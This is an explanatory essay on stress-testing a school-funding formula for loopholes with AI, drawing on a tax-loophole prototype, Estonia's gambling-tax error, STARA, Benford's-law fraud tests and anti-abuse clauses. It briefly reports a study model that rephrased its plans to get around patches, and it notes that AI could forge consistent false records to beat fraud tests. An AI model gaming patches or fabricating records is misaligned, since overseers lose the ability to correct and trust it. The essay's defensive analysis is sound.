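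A spreadsheet can then calculate what each plan would earn. Liu and colleagues decided in advance how their simulator would work because people and models gave inconsistent answers when asked to judge a plan's consequences directly. Consequences are easier to work out under a funding formula because the payment is arithmetic, but someone still has to judge whether a district could carry out the plan.

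The prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* suggests another way to search for loopholes. It generates many ways for a company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent, then keeps those in which the company does business in the same four countries. Since these plans are economically equivalent, they should leave the company with about the same after-tax profit. If some leave it with much more, the program checks which legal provisions those plans use unusually often. It traced the most profitable group to two provisions of Dutch tax law that are part of a well-known avoidance scheme.

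The researchers had chosen both the example scheme and the laws, so the program found a scheme they already knew about. The comparison would still suit school funding. A state could generate hundreds of versions of one district, with the same children and services but different labels, boundaries and enrolment dates, and investigate any version that received much more money than the rest.

In the fourth step, experts check the findings, and their time may limit the whole process. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that lawyers for the US Congress spend longer fixing bills drafted by AI than they would spend drafting the bills themselves. Reviewing exploits is a different job, but it needs similar expertise. Suppose red-teaming produces 500 findings and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours. If the spreadsheet shows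 that 300 don't raise the payment and another 150 are duplicates, the experts need to check only the remaining 50, which takes 100 hours.

The last step is to repair the formula's mechanism instead of its wording. The state could ban transfers in the month before the count, but a district could transfer pupils a month earlier, much as Liu and colleagues' model rephrased its plans to get around patches. Paying per poor pupil removes the gain from both the transfer and the split. A district would still earn $1,250 for falsely labelling a pupil as poor, so the state would also need to check labels, for example by matching them to benefit records. It should then retest the whole draft, because a repair can create a new loophole.

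### Governments that have used AI to examine rules

Estonia has come closest to this kind of testing, after an expensive mistake. Its parliament meant to lower the tax on online gambling gradually from 6% to 4%, but the provisions for 2026 mentioned only games of skill. Leaving out games of chance made online casinos tax-free, at an estimated cost of €2 million a month. ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* gives one MP's account, in which a ministry comment introduced the faulty wording in September, a correction removed it in November, and the version for the second reading put it back.

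Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, asked two AI models, Claude and Gemini, whether the old law and the amendment contained inconsistencies. Both found the error immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. Ilves already knew there was an error, so this was a much easier test than checking a bill that may contain none. He then spent a few hours building a tool that checks every draft bill submitted to parliament for inconsistencies, ambiguous wording and unintended consequences. Officials said they had used it to correct mistakes in other bills. But the tool reads only the draft, not the existing law it would change, and Ilves admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are pedantic.

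American governments have mainly used AI to find rules they might want to delete. The best-documented system is STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, which a team at Stanford University built to list every provision of a given kind in a legal code. As Surani, Gailmard and colleagues explain in *What Is the Law?*, STARA divides the code into passages of about 1,000 words and attaches to each passage the definitions, headings and introductory phrases it depends on. A keyword filter then selects likely passages, and a language model compares each one with the user's description.

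San Francisco's city attorney used STARA to list the city's commissions, because nobody knew how many there were. It found all 111 known commissions that fitted the city's definition and 33 others, and about 94% of its results were correct. The search took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing, compared with an estimated $3,000 for city staff. The $0.86 does not include the time people need to check the results.

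STARA was less reliable on details. It extracted the prohibited act, severity and penalty from federal criminal laws fully correctly in 76% of a sample of 50. A state could use it to help with the first step of testing, by listing every law that relies on the same poverty label as its new formula. An expert would still have to read the provisions it found, and Surani and colleagues did not test whether it could find exploits.

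The city also used the tool to find every report its laws require. City departments judged which reports they still needed, and the city attorney proposed deleting or merging 174, or 36% of those the city could change (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology* (2025)). The city's legislature passed the resulting ordinance 7–4 in July 2026. Mission Local (2026) reports that several members found its 362 pages too broad to follow, and one used Claude to understand them. The ordinance reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Late amendments restored some other reports, including those on sexual harassment. A state that simplified its school-funding law this way could delete the reports that reveal gaming.

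Other governments have taken up similar tools:

- New York, California and Maryland have worked with the Stanford team on reporting requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). New York's governor then ordered agencies to review outdated rules, fees and reports.
- Virginia paid $150,000 for a three-month trial in which AI agents sorted regulations that a statute requires from those an agency could cut, as Reason reports.
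- Ohio's software has flagged about 900 obsolete rules for officials to review (Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations*).

All of these projects looked for outdated or duplicated provisions. They could all miss a notch that pays $250,000 per label, because it is neither.

### Monitoring after launch

Once a formula is running, the state can check for bunching just above a threshold, as economists did with Spanish town registers. Suppose the threshold is a 40% poverty rate, and earlier data suggest that 20 districts should have rates between 39% and 40%, and another 20 between 40% and 41%. After the launch, the numbers are 8 and 32. About 12 districts have probably crossed the threshold, but the test can't show which of the 32 they are, or whether they cheated or found poor children they had missed. If the state replaces the threshold with a payment per poor pupil, it can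 no longer use this check.

Independent counts can replace it. The state could compare each district's labels with the Census Bureau's poverty estimates and look for districts where the gap has grown since the launch. The size of the gap is less useful because the two sources define poverty differently. This comparison would miss small changes. Ten extra labels raise a count of 1,990 by 0.5%, well within the error of most estimates for a single district. Under the notch, that change was worth $2.5 million. The redesign makes large fraud less tempting and easier to detect. At $1,250 per label, a district with 2,000 poor pupils would have to double its count to gain as much, and almost any outside source would reveal that.

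A third method is to look for invented numbers. In many sets of financial data, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Under this pattern, called Benford's law, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), and later digits are spread more evenly. People who make up numbers seldom reproduce this pattern.

Ensminger and Leder-Luis, in *Detecting Corruption*, applied ten digit tests to spending reports and participant counts from 11 districts in a World Bank aid project in Kenya. Apart from 0 and 5, which people often use for honest rounding, the reports contained too many 2s and 8s and too few 1s and 9s. Two of the tests come closer to showing intent:

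- High digits were too common in the thousands and ten-thousands places, where they add the most money. Careless bookkeeping would not consistently favour the valuable digits.
- The unusual digits were most common where the numbers of men and women at an event added up to a round total. Staff may have invented a total, such as 80, and then split it into 42 women and 38 men.

The World Bank had separately audited the receipts in five of these districts. In four of them, auditors considered 62% to 75% of transactions suspicious, and the reports failed six or seven of the ten tests. In the fifth, auditors considered 44% suspicious, and the reports failed three tests. The agreement between the audits and the tests is encouraging, but five districts are very few, and none was known to be honest. The tests also depend on analysing different writers' reports separately. First digits looked normal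 when the researchers combined all 11 districts, although seven districts failed that test individually.

Digit tests would miss most of the gaming in school funding. They need hundreds of numbers, and a district may report only one poverty count a year. Numbers that vary little, such as class sizes, don't follow Benford's law even when they are accurate. If a school relabels a real child, it doesn't invent a number. The tests would work better on expense claims or on the many small counts behind a total.

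Ensminger and Leder-Luis argue that fraudsters could not easily beat the tests even if they knew about them, because staff would have to coordinate their false figures and match them to receipts, bank statements and vehicle logs. That argument was reasonable when people had to do this by hand. AI could generate a consistent set of false records with much less effort, though it could not make a bank or supplier confirm them.

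### Revising the formula and recovering money

If monitoring finds a gap in the formula, someone needs the authority and a reason to close it. American federal agencies generally don't have to reassess old rules, and voluntary reviews have achieved little, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. A fixed review date would help. The Stanford team's model law makes reporting requirements expire automatically, but if a funding formula expired that way, schools could lose their money when legislators missed the deadline. It would be safer to keep the old formula in force and require a public review and a vote every few years. The state would also need a faster procedure for urgent repairs. Estonia's parliament corrected its gambling law in February 2026, soon after the error came to light, but nobody there was defending the mistake, whereas a district that has hired teachers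 with money from a gap will defend it.

The state can usually reclaim money that a recipient got by misreporting, though often not all of it. After the audit in Kenya, the government agreed to repay the World Bank $3.8 million, or 1.7% of the $224 million the project spent. The audit covered only two years of spending in seven districts, not the full $224 million, but the repayment still looks small compared with the share of suspicious transactions.

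Repayment alone is also a weak deterrent. If auditors catch one false claim in five, a district that gains $12,500 from a false claim and only has to repay it if caught still keeps $10,000 on average. The expected profit would fall to zero if the district had to pay a total of $62,500 when caught, five times what it gained.

A government may be unable to reclaim money from a recipient that followed the law as written. Some Estonian gambling companies offered to keep paying, but the finance ministry said the payments could not legally count as tax (Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*). Companies made voluntary payments anyway, and the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed the money on to the country's cultural fund. A government can't rely on a thousand school districts to make voluntary repayments. It could instead make each payment provisional until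 an audit period ends, and state in advance which errors will lead to a correction. Districts would have to keep some money in reserve, which would be hardest for the poorest ones.

### Anti-abuse clauses

Many countries also deal with unforeseen tax exploits through a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the authorities ignore an artificial arrangement even if it complies with every specific provision. Under a 2010 law in the United States, where the economic substance doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from its effect on tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Britain's rule, in force since 2013, covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must ask for an independent panel's opinion before applying it.

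A funding law could include a similar test, in a clause under which the state would refuse extra money if an arrangement changed neither need nor service and its main purpose was to raise the payment. The clause would apply to a district that moved 25 better-off pupils to another school on paper for count week while they stayed in the same classrooms. A district that held a sign-up fair and found ten poor children it had missed would still get the extra money, even if it held the fair for that reason. The clause would not have helped Estonia, where the casinos did nothing artificial and the law failed to tax them.

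The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps to show where such a clause belongs. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what the law requires, whereas a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision until after people have acted. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to follow or enforce them, so Kaplow favours rules for situations that occur often and standards for rare, varied ones.

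On that reasoning, a state should define poverty labels by rule, because schools apply them thousands of times a year, and keep the anti-abuse clause for unusual schemes. If writing a new rule costs $200,000 and judging one case under the clause costs $5,000, the rule becomes cheaper after 40 similar cases. If AI helps many districts find the same exploit, the state will reach 40 cases sooner. If AI helps each district find a different exploit, the clause will remain necessary, but officials may have too many cases to judge.

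The clause also makes funding less certain for honest recipients. A district that merges two half-empty schools may save money, serve its pupils better and qualify for a larger grant, yet worry that officials will call the merger artificial. Officials could also use the clause against districts run by their political opponents. Advance rulings, which some tax authorities already offer, would reduce the uncertainty. The district would describe the merger before carrying it out, and the state would give a binding answer in time for the district to set its budget. An independent panel that published its reasons would reduce the risk of political misuse, though those reasons would also show other districts how far they could go without triggering the clause.
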